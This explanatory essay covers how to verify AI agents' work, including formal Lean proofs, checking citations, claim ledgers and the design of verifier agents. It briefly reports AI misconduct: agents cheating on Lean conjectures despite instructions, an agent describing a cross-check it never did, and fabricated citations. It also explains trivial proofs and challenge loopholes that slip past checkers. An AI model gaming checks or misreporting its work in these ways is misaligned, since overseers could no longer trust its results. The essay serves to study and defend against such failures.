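Whether generated tests find a fault depends heavily on how the inputs are chosen. If a fraction q of the generated inputs triggers a fault, the chance that n independent inputs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, a generator that picks a table's number of rows uniformly from 0 to 999 produces an empty table once in a thousand times on average. The chance of getting no empty table is about 90% after a hundred tables and still about 5% after 3,000. Tools such as Hypothesis, a Python library, therefore favour small and extreme inputs. When they find a failure, they also look for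 a simpler input that fails, so the producer might receive a table with no rows instead of one with 700.

The property a test checks can be too weak. For example, if an export function writes a badly formed file that only its own import function can read, a test that exports and re-imports the data still passes. A separate program that reads the same format would reveal the error.

### What Lean guarantees

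The tests so far try particular inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input at once, including ones nobody thought of. The best-known tool for writing such proofs is currently Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

Someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean. Lean's kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements accepted without proof). The writer's confidence or reputation does not affect the result.

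The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks:

- Check marks in the editor show that the kernel accepted this proof, but an earlier theorem that the proof relies on may still be incomplete. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof.
- A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes those gaps. A finished proof should rely on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
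- A tool called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some faults in how Lean recorded them.
- A tool called comparator starts from a "challenge" file, in which a trusted party has written the statement in advance. It confirms that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including every definition the statement uses, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that one or more kernels accept it.

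The manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be deliberately misleading, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. One reason for caution is that when Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web. The kernel can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for a bug that could let a false theorem through, which is a good reason to use a second, independently written checker.

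These faults are rare, and a proof that passes comparator with several kernels is far stronger evidence than any number of tests. But it proves only the formal statement, and Lean can't check whether that statement is the one its author intended.

### When the statement is wrong

Suppose an export function must produce a valid file for an empty table, and a producer proves this theorem about it: "For every table t, if the export produces a file, the file is valid." The proof may be correct, but it doesn't show that the function meets the requirement. The theorem is also true of a function that produces no file for an empty table, because the condition after "if" is then false.

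*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics. The theorem in words is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges.) For a set K and a function f, the correct formal version requires K to contain at least one point and then states

there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

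One plausible mistranslation omits the requirement that K contain a point. It is false, because an empty set has no point at which f could reach a maximum. Another mistranslation swaps the order:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

This is true of any function, since x can be y. The swapped version is more dangerous for a verification loop than the false one. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of the false version, but it will accept a one-line proof of the swapped version, which is trivial but looks like the theorem.

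Other mistakes come from Lean's own conventions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, lists examples. One is that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. A formula that looks like the textbook's can therefore mean something else. Sometimes the textbook itself has the error, and a faithful translation preserves it.

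These mistakes are common. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, using 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent that could use Lean and other tools as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning by two language models. That check rejects some faithful translations, so the true share is probably a little higher. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the check of meaning. A producer that keeps editing until the error messages stop may end up with a statement that Lean accepts but that doesn't match the meaning of the original.

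Newer models translate statements much better. One of the two judges accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 working without tools. That judge still rejected about one in six of the newer models' translations.

The problem is worse when nobody reads the statements. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Meta also checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI models. For one of the books, Meta's paper reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements. A critic in the Lean community went through them and couldn't find any without a fatal error. This was one critic's review of one book, but a difference in strictness can't easily explain the gap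 between 56% and zero.

Checking a statement means reading it together with every definition it uses. It also helps to test the definitions on simple cases with known answers, and to prove that at least one object meets the theorem's conditions. Software specifications need the same care. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took extensive iteration to make the specification match the intended behaviour.

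Fixing the statement in advance prevents a producer from quietly changing it, but the statement can still leave a loophole. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge to define a statement S and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The challenge's writer wants S to be "true" or "false", but a solver can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires a further verifier, possibly a human, for challenges that leave a definition open.

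### A prover and a verifier, then Lean

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, combined a verifier agent with Lean and a human check of the statement. One instance of GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A second instance either accepts it or describes every logical flaw it finds, without suggesting repairs. A new prover then receives the rejected proof and the criticism. This continues for up to 15 rounds. In practice, two verifiers with slightly different instructions read each proof in turn. Each instance is used only once, partly because Le Duc and Liberti thought that a prover that could see its earlier attempts might be slow to try new ideas.

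Once the verifier accepts a proof, the prover translates it into Lean. A human compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with those of the original, readable proof. Lean checks the steps between, so the human doesn't have to read them. If both checks are done correctly, the formal proof is valid. But the readable proof may still contain an error, because nobody has compared it with the Lean version line by line.

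The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also settled 22 of 66 conjectures in number theory, 17 by proof and five by refutation, and 16 of these had been open. GPT-5 was poor at writing Lean, and a human had to write almost all the code in all but a handful of cases. Le Duc and Liberti had not finished the Lean work when they published, and they warned readers not to trust the proofs yet. The totals therefore count results that the GPT-5 verifiers accepted, which is weaker evidence than the full procedure would give.

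### Navier–Stokes

Less than a year later, an AI model wrote the Lean code instead of humans. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI published both the Lean files and a written proof, so anyone can rerun the check, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

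The exact statement matters here. The official description of the problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. In versions A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In versions C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth force, its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This solves the prize problem but doesn't refute A or B, which are about flows without a force. Someone who hears only that "Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up" might wrongly assume that A and B have been refuted.

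Lean has also changed when mathematicians announce results. On the same day, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related results from work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Computational Complexity reports that the three results made public had Lean-verified proofs, and that Buckmaster held back another because its verification hadn't finished, which in a verification loop counts as "not verified".

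### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and shows which ones still need a proof.

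Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes agents that usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. This saved work, since an agent can spend hours trying to prove something false. One false lemma passed its first review. The reviewer had argued that a certain case was fine, but another agent computed the case and found a counterexample.

On the eleventh evening, the Prove2Me platform marked the final theorem "Proved". One agent told the human team that the theorem should still be described as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The caution was justified because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements it depended on. If theorem P relies on Q and Q relies on P, both can pass such a check although neither has been proved. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the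 platform, and a day later it built them as a single project. Comparator then confirmed the final statement, and a second, independently written kernel accepted every declaration.

In November Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, which used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They took 28.7 hours and had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and they shared proofs through Git, a system that tracks versions of files. Each agent checked its proof with Lean in its own sandbox, then asked to merge it into the shared main version, where a grader checked it again.

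This arrangement separates claims from evidence. A note in the database saying that a lemma is finished is only a claim, but another agent can check it by finding the proof in the main version and running Lean on it. Few of the 1,000 agents writing notes could judge how reliable another agent was, but they didn't need to for finished proofs.

The agents also didn't choose what to prove. They received 60 statements (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier run. No agent could make a milestone easier by rewording it without departing from the list. The supplied material also gave the agents a large head start, so the 28.7 hours aren't directly comparable with the original 11 days. The new proof is about one-seventh as long as the original, which had 13 million lines.

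Even a proof of that size leaves little for a human to check. The final statement uses only positive integers, addition and powers, and a reader can compare it with Fermat's version in a minute. If one of the thousands of intermediate theorems has a slightly misleading name, the final theorem is still proved, because Lean checked that it follows from those theorems as written. The Navier–Stokes statement takes longer to check because it depends on definitions of smoothness, force and energy. For the export function, someone would have to define a valid file and confirm that the function in the proof is the one users run.

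## Citations and recorded judgements as evidence

A verifier can't check every claim by running a program. Suppose the producer changes the export function so that an empty table becomes a file with only a header row, and reports, "This is valid, because the format's specification requires a header row in every file." A test can confirm that the row is there, but only the specification can show whether it is required. The producer's evidence is a *citation*, a pointer to a source that is supposed to support the claim.

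### Six questions about a citation

A verifier can check a citation by asking six questions in order. The one in the example could fail at any of them:

| Question | How the citation might fail |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The producer made up the link |
| Can the verifier retrieve it? | The page is real but sits behind a login |
| Which passage does the producer mean? | The link leads to a 200-page document, with no section number |
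| Does the passage support the claim? | The passage is about how to encode header names, not whether a header is required |
| Does the claim keep the passage's scope and strength? | The passage only recommends a header row, and only for version 2 of the format |
| Is the source independent of the others cited? | The producer adds two blog posts as confirmation, but both copied the same forum answer |

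A simple program can do most of the checking for the first two questions, while the last three usually take judgement, so it makes sense to take the questions in order.

A claim can be true even if its citation is bad. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written investment reports, describes a report that gave the correct price for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore has its judge assess separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim holds up against all the evidence. The judge may not count the original citation as supporting the claim just because a better source does, or count a failure to retrieve a source as a contradiction.

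The producer can make the third question easy to answer by quoting the source word for word, because a program can then search for the quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on clinical claims. For most models, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of claims, but the models did much worse at supporting claims in full. One kind of failure is the *unsupported addition*, where the quotation supports only part of the sentence. For example, a passage that recommends a header row supports only the first half of "A header row is recommended, and most programs reject files without one."

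A citation can also link to the right page but contradict the claim it is meant to support. In another case from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report claimed that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November.

Errors in a claim's scope or strength are harder to spot, because nearly every word of the claim may appear in the source. Ismay and Smith (2026), in *The Monday Morning Agent*, have a second agent review an analyst agent's evidence, numbers, wording and scope. The second agent can notice that the analyst has distorted what a result means even if every number is right.

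In a multi-agent system, the agent that writes the report may never have opened the sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which the writer works from one-page notes by researcher agents. Annotators compared sentences in the report with those notes and with a list of web addresses the agents had verified. But a sentence can match a note that misreports its source, so a verifier also has to compare the note with the source. If three researcher agents take notes on the same press release, the writer may mistake their notes for evidence from three independent sources.

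### How often citations fail

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often cited pages exist. They tested the links in answers from ten AI systems, mostly of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 generation, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. They counted a link as fabricated if it also had no archived copy, which was true of 3% to 13% of all links.

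The paper's description of its fabrication rates as lower bounds is doubtful, because a real page that went offline before anyone archived it also counts as fabricated, which raises the rate.

The paper also concludes that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, fabricate a larger share of their links than ordinary models with a search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). This gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which fabricated 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than the average for the ordinary models.

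Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because sites blocked automated visitors, though most of those sampled opened in a real browser. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

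A link that opens may still not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the source. A language model then judged whether the source was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Some of the results were:

| Model | Link works | Source is on topic | Source supports the facts |
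|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages would therefore get much too good an impression. But the last column doesn't mean that half of GPT-5.4's sentences are false, because the judge gave a zero whether the source contradicted a fact, didn't contain it or left it uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the writer may not have meant the source to cover them all.

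More searching seems to make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. The direction of the effect is plausible, since both models got worse, but its size is uncertain because GPT-5.4 still scored 48% in the main test, where the leading models averaged between 73 and 211 tool calls.

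Published rates also differ because studies count different things. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. A rate per response makes errors sound more common than they are, because one unsupported statement counts against the whole response. If 5% of statements are unsupported and errors are independent, a response with 20 statements has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one.

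These measurements mostly rely on language models as judges, which also make mistakes. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, compared its citation checker with two law-trained annotators on 148 claims. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims the annotators questioned, and about 80% of its flags were justified. Its true detection rate may be lower, because the annotators saw only the claims the system had extracted and couldn't notice any it had dropped.

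### When a source doesn't mention the claim

A source can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. A verifier limited to "correct" and "incorrect" has no label for the third case, and can easily mark a claim "correct" only because the source doesn't contradict it.

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that uses a service's documentation to draft answers to support questions, and repairs gaps in the documentation. One user reported that a long-running analysis job had disappeared. The agent suggested that another process had replaced the job, or that the default view was hiding it. Both explanations were consistent with the documentation but wrong. Scheduled maintenance had reset the computer during the job, and the restarted job faced an undocumented time limit. A verifier that checked only for contradictions with the documentation would have passed the agent's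 answer.

To measure accuracy, Masoero extracted 1,121 factual claims from 192 of the agent's answers. Three language models compared each claim with the reply from the human engineer who had resolved the question. They could call a claim correct only if the reply addressed it and agreed. By majority vote, 245 claims were correct, 57 were incorrect and 813 were unverifiable. (The judges split three ways on the other six.) The agent's accuracy depends almost entirely on how one counts the unverifiable claims:

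| Treatment of the 813 unverifiable claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1,058 of 1,121 (94.4%) |
| Leave them out | 245 of 302 (81.1%) |
| Count them as errors | 245 of 1,121 (21.9%) |

The paper reports the last two figures. The 94.4% counts a missing answer as agreement. It mostly reflects how short the engineers' replies were, and even shorter replies would have made the agent look more accurate.

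The 81.1% is uncertain. A fourth model, from the same developer as the agent's model, judged 279 claims correct and 164 incorrect, which gives 63%. A human who re-labelled 51 of the claims was more lenient than the panel, and agreement between them was only fair.

"Unverifiable" is also a useful verdict because it shows where information is missing. In Masoero's system, agents propose documentation changes to fill these gaps, and a human reviews them. After the documentation was repaired, judges preferred the agent's new answer 71.4% of the time on 35 questions where it had been unsure.

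No single passage can support a claim that something does not exist, such as "No version of the specification forbids empty files". *GANDR* lists such claims as a known weak spot. To check this one, the verifier has to search all the versions and save a list of what it searched. A missing entry can settle a claim only if the source is complete. If a shop records every refund in one database, the absence of a refund there refutes "I issued the refund", but its absence from an email thread doesn't.

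### Pramāṇa's four types of claim

Some claims rest on judgements that neither a program nor a passage can settle, such as whether a loan applicant is creditworthy. A verifier can still check the record of how an agent reached the judgement. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for such records, so that auditors can recheck claims from different companies' agents in the same way. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for the means of gaining valid knowledge. Each claim belongs to one of four types:

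| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The exported file is 42 bytes long" | Fetch the stored record and compare the value |
| Inference | "The file is valid, because it has a header row and rule 3 accepts any file with one" | Apply the named rule to the stated premises again |
| Analogy | "This crash resembles last month's crash on blank lines" | Recompute the similarity to the earlier case |
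| Citation | "The specification recommends a header row" | Fetch the source and look for the quoted passage |

Every check returns VERIFIED, REJECTED or UNVERIFIABLE. Kadaboina illustrates the format with an insurance agent that places an applicant in a price tier. A measurement claim records the applicant's credit score, debts and past claims. An inference claim records the rule that assigns the tier, and a citation claim quotes the company's policy. An auditor can repeat all three checks, but they don't show whether the rule is fair or predicts risk. Kadaboina leaves those questions to regulators.

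Checks on measurements and citations use no language model, so they give the same result every time, but they are shallow. In the insurance example, the citation check confirms that the quoted passage is in the source. This covers the first three of the six questions, but not whether the passage supports the claim. The record also includes a hash of the source, and the verifier must reject the claim if the hash has changed. Correcting a typo elsewhere on the page would therefore make the verifier reject a claim whose citation is still sound. UNVERIFIABLE would be a better verdict.

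The analogy check is weaker, because if the producer doesn't record a similarity score, the claim passes as long as the computation produces any score, even a very low one. Kadaboina acknowledges this and advises regulated users to require a score. For inferences and analogies, the check may also call a language model, whose answer can change between runs. An auditor can then see the model's input and answer, but may not be able to reproduce the verdict.

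Kadaboina's pilot on 100 programming problems tests the rival approach, in which language models review another model's work, and doesn't test Pramāṇa itself. For each problem, a program planted a bug in a copy of the reference solution. Panels of three reviewers then voted on both versions:

| Panel | Buggy versions caught | Reference solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three times | 98% | 51% |
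| Three different Claude models | 98% | 27% |
| Models from three companies | 98% | 47% |

Some of the apparent false alarms were valid objections. The panel of Claude models rejected 5% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and 42% in MBPP, the two collections that supplied the problems. On inspection, some of the MBPP solutions had real faults that their tests missed. One person made these judgements, and Kadaboina chose the reviewers' instructions using some of the same problems, so the pilot can't show how much of the difference between the two rates comes from faulty solutions. It also provides no evidence that Pramāṇa's records lead to fewer wrong decisions.

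### PRIME's ledger

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, go further by not letting an agent report a conclusion unless the record justifies it. In their example, a company investigates a report of a software flaw only if the report has a description and either

- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or
- a reference to a published advisory, with its web address.

Each sufficient combination of conditions is a *route*. PRIME fixes all the routes before checking begins, so an agent can't relax the rules after a check fails. A separate program, the runtime, keeps a *ledger* that marks each condition as true, false or unknown. Conclusions are ranked by strength. If P(d) is the set of routes to conclusion d, and z is the ledger, then the runtime allows the agent to report conclusion c only when

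some route in P(d) is fully established in z, for some d at least as strong as c.

If the curator's review is missing, the first route fails, and PRIME does not accept the report. It directs the agent to the published advisory, which could still complete the second route. If the agent stops too soon, PRIME can run the remaining checks itself.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records, such as drug recalls and financial filings. An agent that could see the routes and its own ledger still reported unsupported conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks. With PRIME, the rate was zero. But refusal alone made the agent less useful, because it often settled for a weak conclusion. Its average score for supported conclusions was 30.1 out of 100, compared with 38.0 for the unrestricted agent. The score rose to 45.5 with PRIME's directions, and to 59.2, the maximum possible on these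 tasks, when PRIME also ran the remaining checks itself.

The zero was guaranteed in advance, because the benchmark's definition of a supported conclusion was the same set of routes that PRIME enforced, and its checks always returned the right values. As Khosravi and Huo put it, "Authorization is not truth": PRIME compares the ledger with fixed rules, not with the world. If the runtime works correctly, they prove that

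Pr(wrong conclusion) ≤ Pr(wrong rules) + Pr(wrong entry in the ledger).

Two further experiments show how much the terms on the right matter. In the first, a language model's judgements of text passages replaced some of the exact checks. PRIME then reported unsupported conclusions on 4.6% of 240 tasks, slightly more than the unrestricted agent's 4.2%. Once a wrong judgement was in the ledger, PRIME treated it like any other entry. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement lowered the rate to 0.8% and added 1.2 model calls per task.

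In the other experiment, the rules were wrong. A language model turned the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into a set of routes, but left out the extra time that sponsors get when they file certain certificates. On 600 real trials, PRIME with the remaining checks reported unsupported conclusions for 3.2%, while the unrestricted agent reported none. The unrestricted agent was safer because it usually stopped at weaker conclusions, whereas PRIME drew the strongest ones that the faulty rules allowed.

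### Evidence files

To use PRIME, someone has to break a judgement into conditions. Niko Matsakis, in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), describes a looser method for requirements that are hard to state precisely, such as "a warning must be displayed on every relevant form in a prominent fashion". The agent decides whether the program meets the requirement, then writes an *evidence file* listing the inputs it used and explaining its reasoning.

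Each time someone changes the program, an automatic check confirms that the evidence files exist and that the listed inputs are still accurate. If an input has changed, the check fails until an agent judges the requirement again. The check can't assess the reasoning, which is ordinary prose.

Matsakis built a small tool called Habeas Codicem to try this out. Developers write requirements into the program's documentation and can label the functions and tests that belong to each one. The evidence file must include those functions and tests, so an agent can't leave out an inconvenient one. The tool also instructs the agent to ask a human before it edits a requirement.

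For the export function, an evidence file could address whether the sixteen tests cover everything the requirement means by "empty", which no test report shows. The agent might list the function and the tests as inputs and explain that the tests cover a file with no bytes and a file with only a header row. If a developer later rewrites the function, the check fails and an agent has to consider the question again. But if the change is in another function that the agent forgot to list, and nobody labelled it, the old judgement stands.

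Matsakis expects the files to work like a ratchet, so that judgements only improve. Later agents, which may be better, can re-examine old reasoning and find what was missed, even if no input has changed. This seems plausible, but Matsakis reports no measurements, and a new agent can also replace a right judgement with a wrong one. Or it can defer to the old explanation, as the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment deferred to a false note from an expert. It would be safer for the new agent to reach its own judgement before reading the old one.

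### Detailed records of wrong judgements

A detailed explanation can describe work that nobody did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports on an agent that analysed two old books about heredity. In its report, the agent described a cross-check against a catalogue of 30 annotations from one book and 14 from the other, and claimed to have coded both texts in full. The agent's code contained no such catalogue, and the downloaded texts were truncated. A language model graded the report without comparing it with the code, and gave it full marks on every dimension.

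The invention in that case came to light because the code and the downloads still existed, and someone could compare them with the report. If only the report had survived, the cross-check would have looked real. Records also help people fix errors in bulk. Khosravi and Huo applied their faulty rules to 1,999 trials and got 70 unsupported conclusions, 55 of which involved the certificates the rules had overlooked. Adding one exception to the rules could correct most of these at once, whereas someone would have to investigate 70 unexplained mistakes one by one.

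These benefits come after the mistake, and only if someone reads the record. An orchestrator that has to decide now whether to accept the export function gains little from an evidence file that no other agent has examined. It can treat as verified that the file exists and its inputs are current, but not that the tests are sufficient.

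## What a separate verifier agent sees and does

Whoever starts a verifier agent has to decide what it may read, what it may run and whether it works alone. The first automatic judges were language models that read an output and graded it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed giving the judge tools so that it could look through the files another agent had produced. It tested this judge on 55 software tasks that three human experts had also judged. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the judge with tools agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with 60–70% typically for ordinary language-model judges. The 2024 system is now mostly of historical interest.

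### A fresh context

A model can review work in the conversation that produced it or in a new session, and Anthropic's guidance for developers describes a use for each. The producer tests its work and fixes mistakes throughout the task. A verifier with a fresh context can then make the final check, so that the producer's assumptions don't affect the verdict. For example, if the producer blames a crash on a missing header row, its conversation will contain reasons to believe that, which a verifier in a new session won't see.

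The evidence that a fresh context helps by itself is fairly weak. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The model found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the session that had produced the text, with about three false findings per text in the fresh session and four in the old one. Overall, the two sessions didn't differ significantly, but a second review in the old session did clearly worse than a fresh one. Song had first reported a wider advantage, but withdrew it after excluding a run with unverifiable records. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the fresh reviewer also couldn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

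A verifier that doesn't see the original request can do a much worse review. Suppose a developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design document says five minutes. A reviewer who reads only the document can't know that this is wrong. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this effect by planting nine defects in each of 47 design documents. Every reviewer was a fresh session of the same model, but some also received the conversation in which the developer had settled the design.

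| Defect | Found with the document only | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits a decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The document conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The document contains a visible error | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2% was expected because Farrag chose conflicts that the document alone wouldn't reveal. The more useful result is that seeing the conversation greatly improved detection of missing decisions and did almost no harm elsewhere.

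A verifier can therefore start with a fresh context, but it should receive the original request and every later decision by the user. If the user said halfway through that an empty export must contain a header row, a verifier that has only the first message might pass a file without one. Farrag's scripted conversations mainly recorded decisions, though, so they don't show what happens when a verifier also reads a producer's mistaken reasoning.

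### The producer's explanation

*Don't Read the Log* (2026) makes a strong case for withholding the producer's account of its work from the verifier. In its tests, judge models decided whether a generated video showed a requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug. When three open-weight models also received the producer's account, they accepted 78–90% of the clips in which the event was visibly missing. Leading closed models resisted the account. The paper recommends showing the verifier, for each requirement, only the evidence that can establish whether it was met.

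*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found no such effect in code review. Three judges assessed code changes, sometimes with the producer's real final message and sometimes with a message the same producer had written about another problem. The real message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.2 to +0.7 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. So the risk seems to depend on the judge and the kind of work.

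Telling the verifier to ignore other opinions can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Brown and colleagues, whose judges deferred to a false note from an expert, added a one-line warning to Claude Sonnet 4.6's instructions. The share of correct verdicts that a note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

The producer's report can also save time by showing where to look. Vercel's *Verify in fresh context*, a lesson for developers, offers a sensible compromise. The verifier receives the original issue, the approved specification, the changed code and the producer's test evidence, but not the producer's private reasoning. It may use the evidence to choose checks, but it must rerun them in its own sandbox. *Claim Verifier Agent*, a set of instructions for checking academic papers, is stricter and gives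 the verifier only the extracted claims, the sources and a question about each claim. That works for citations, which can be checked against the source, but a verifier checking the export function also needs the code.

### Reading, running and changing

A verifier that can read code but not run it has to predict what the code would do, and it often reports faults that don't exist. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

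Running the code replaces some of this guesswork. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the verifier can write and run its own tests in a sandbox. It must submit a short program that prints a test input along with its verdict. If it rejects the code, someone else can run the code on that input and see whether it fails.

A verifier that can run the work shouldn't be able to change it. If it can edit the export function, it might repair the crash, see the export succeed and approve a version that the orchestrator never receives. Banning all writes would rule out the many tests that write files, so one solution is to give the verifier a disposable copy of the final state. *VeriCUA* adds further safeguards. Its verifier may use only commands from a fixed list, and a program compares digests of important files before and after each check. On a simulated phone, it also saves a snapshot of the final state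 so that anyone can repeat the check on the same state. However, a copy may not reproduce a live database or an outside email service.

### One verifier or several

Several agents can also share the checking. Sun and colleagues use six roles. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which checks research papers written by agents, has one agent plan how to repeat an experiment and another install the software and run it. Each role then has less to read, and one role's conclusions are less likely to shape another's. But splitting the work takes more model calls, and information can get lost between roles.

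More stages don't guarantee better results. Farrag also tested a Google plugin that reviews a design in five stages. Without access to the conversation, it found 44.9% of the planted defects and typically took nine minutes. One reviewer found 50.4% in under two minutes. Three independent reviewers together found 54.4% and took less time than the plugin, though someone had to read about 69 findings per document. The plugin's stages mostly reread the same document, so this result isn't evidence against adding a role that does something new, such as running the code.

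### Gandalf

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Gandalf, an open-source verifier that works alone. It starts in the same environment after the producer has finished, and receives the task, the producer's final message and a list of requirements. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account and can't change the original. For each requirement, it decides which files to open and which commands to run, then returns "met" or "unmet" with its reasons and evidence.

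The first argument for this design is that nobody can plan the steps in advance, because even similar requirements may need different files and tools. The second is that converting files to text destroys evidence. For example, a spreadsheet turned into text may show the right total but not whether a formula calculated it or someone typed it in.

Dücker and colleagues measured accuracy with *F1*, a score that combines two kinds of error. If C is the number of unmet requirements that the verifier catches, A the number of false alarms and M the number of false acceptances, then

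F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M).

Suppose 30 of 100 requirements are unmet. A verifier that catches 27 of them but also rejects three that are met has an F1 of 54/60, or 0.9. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because a verifier that always answers "met" would be right 70% of the time, even though its F1 would be 0.

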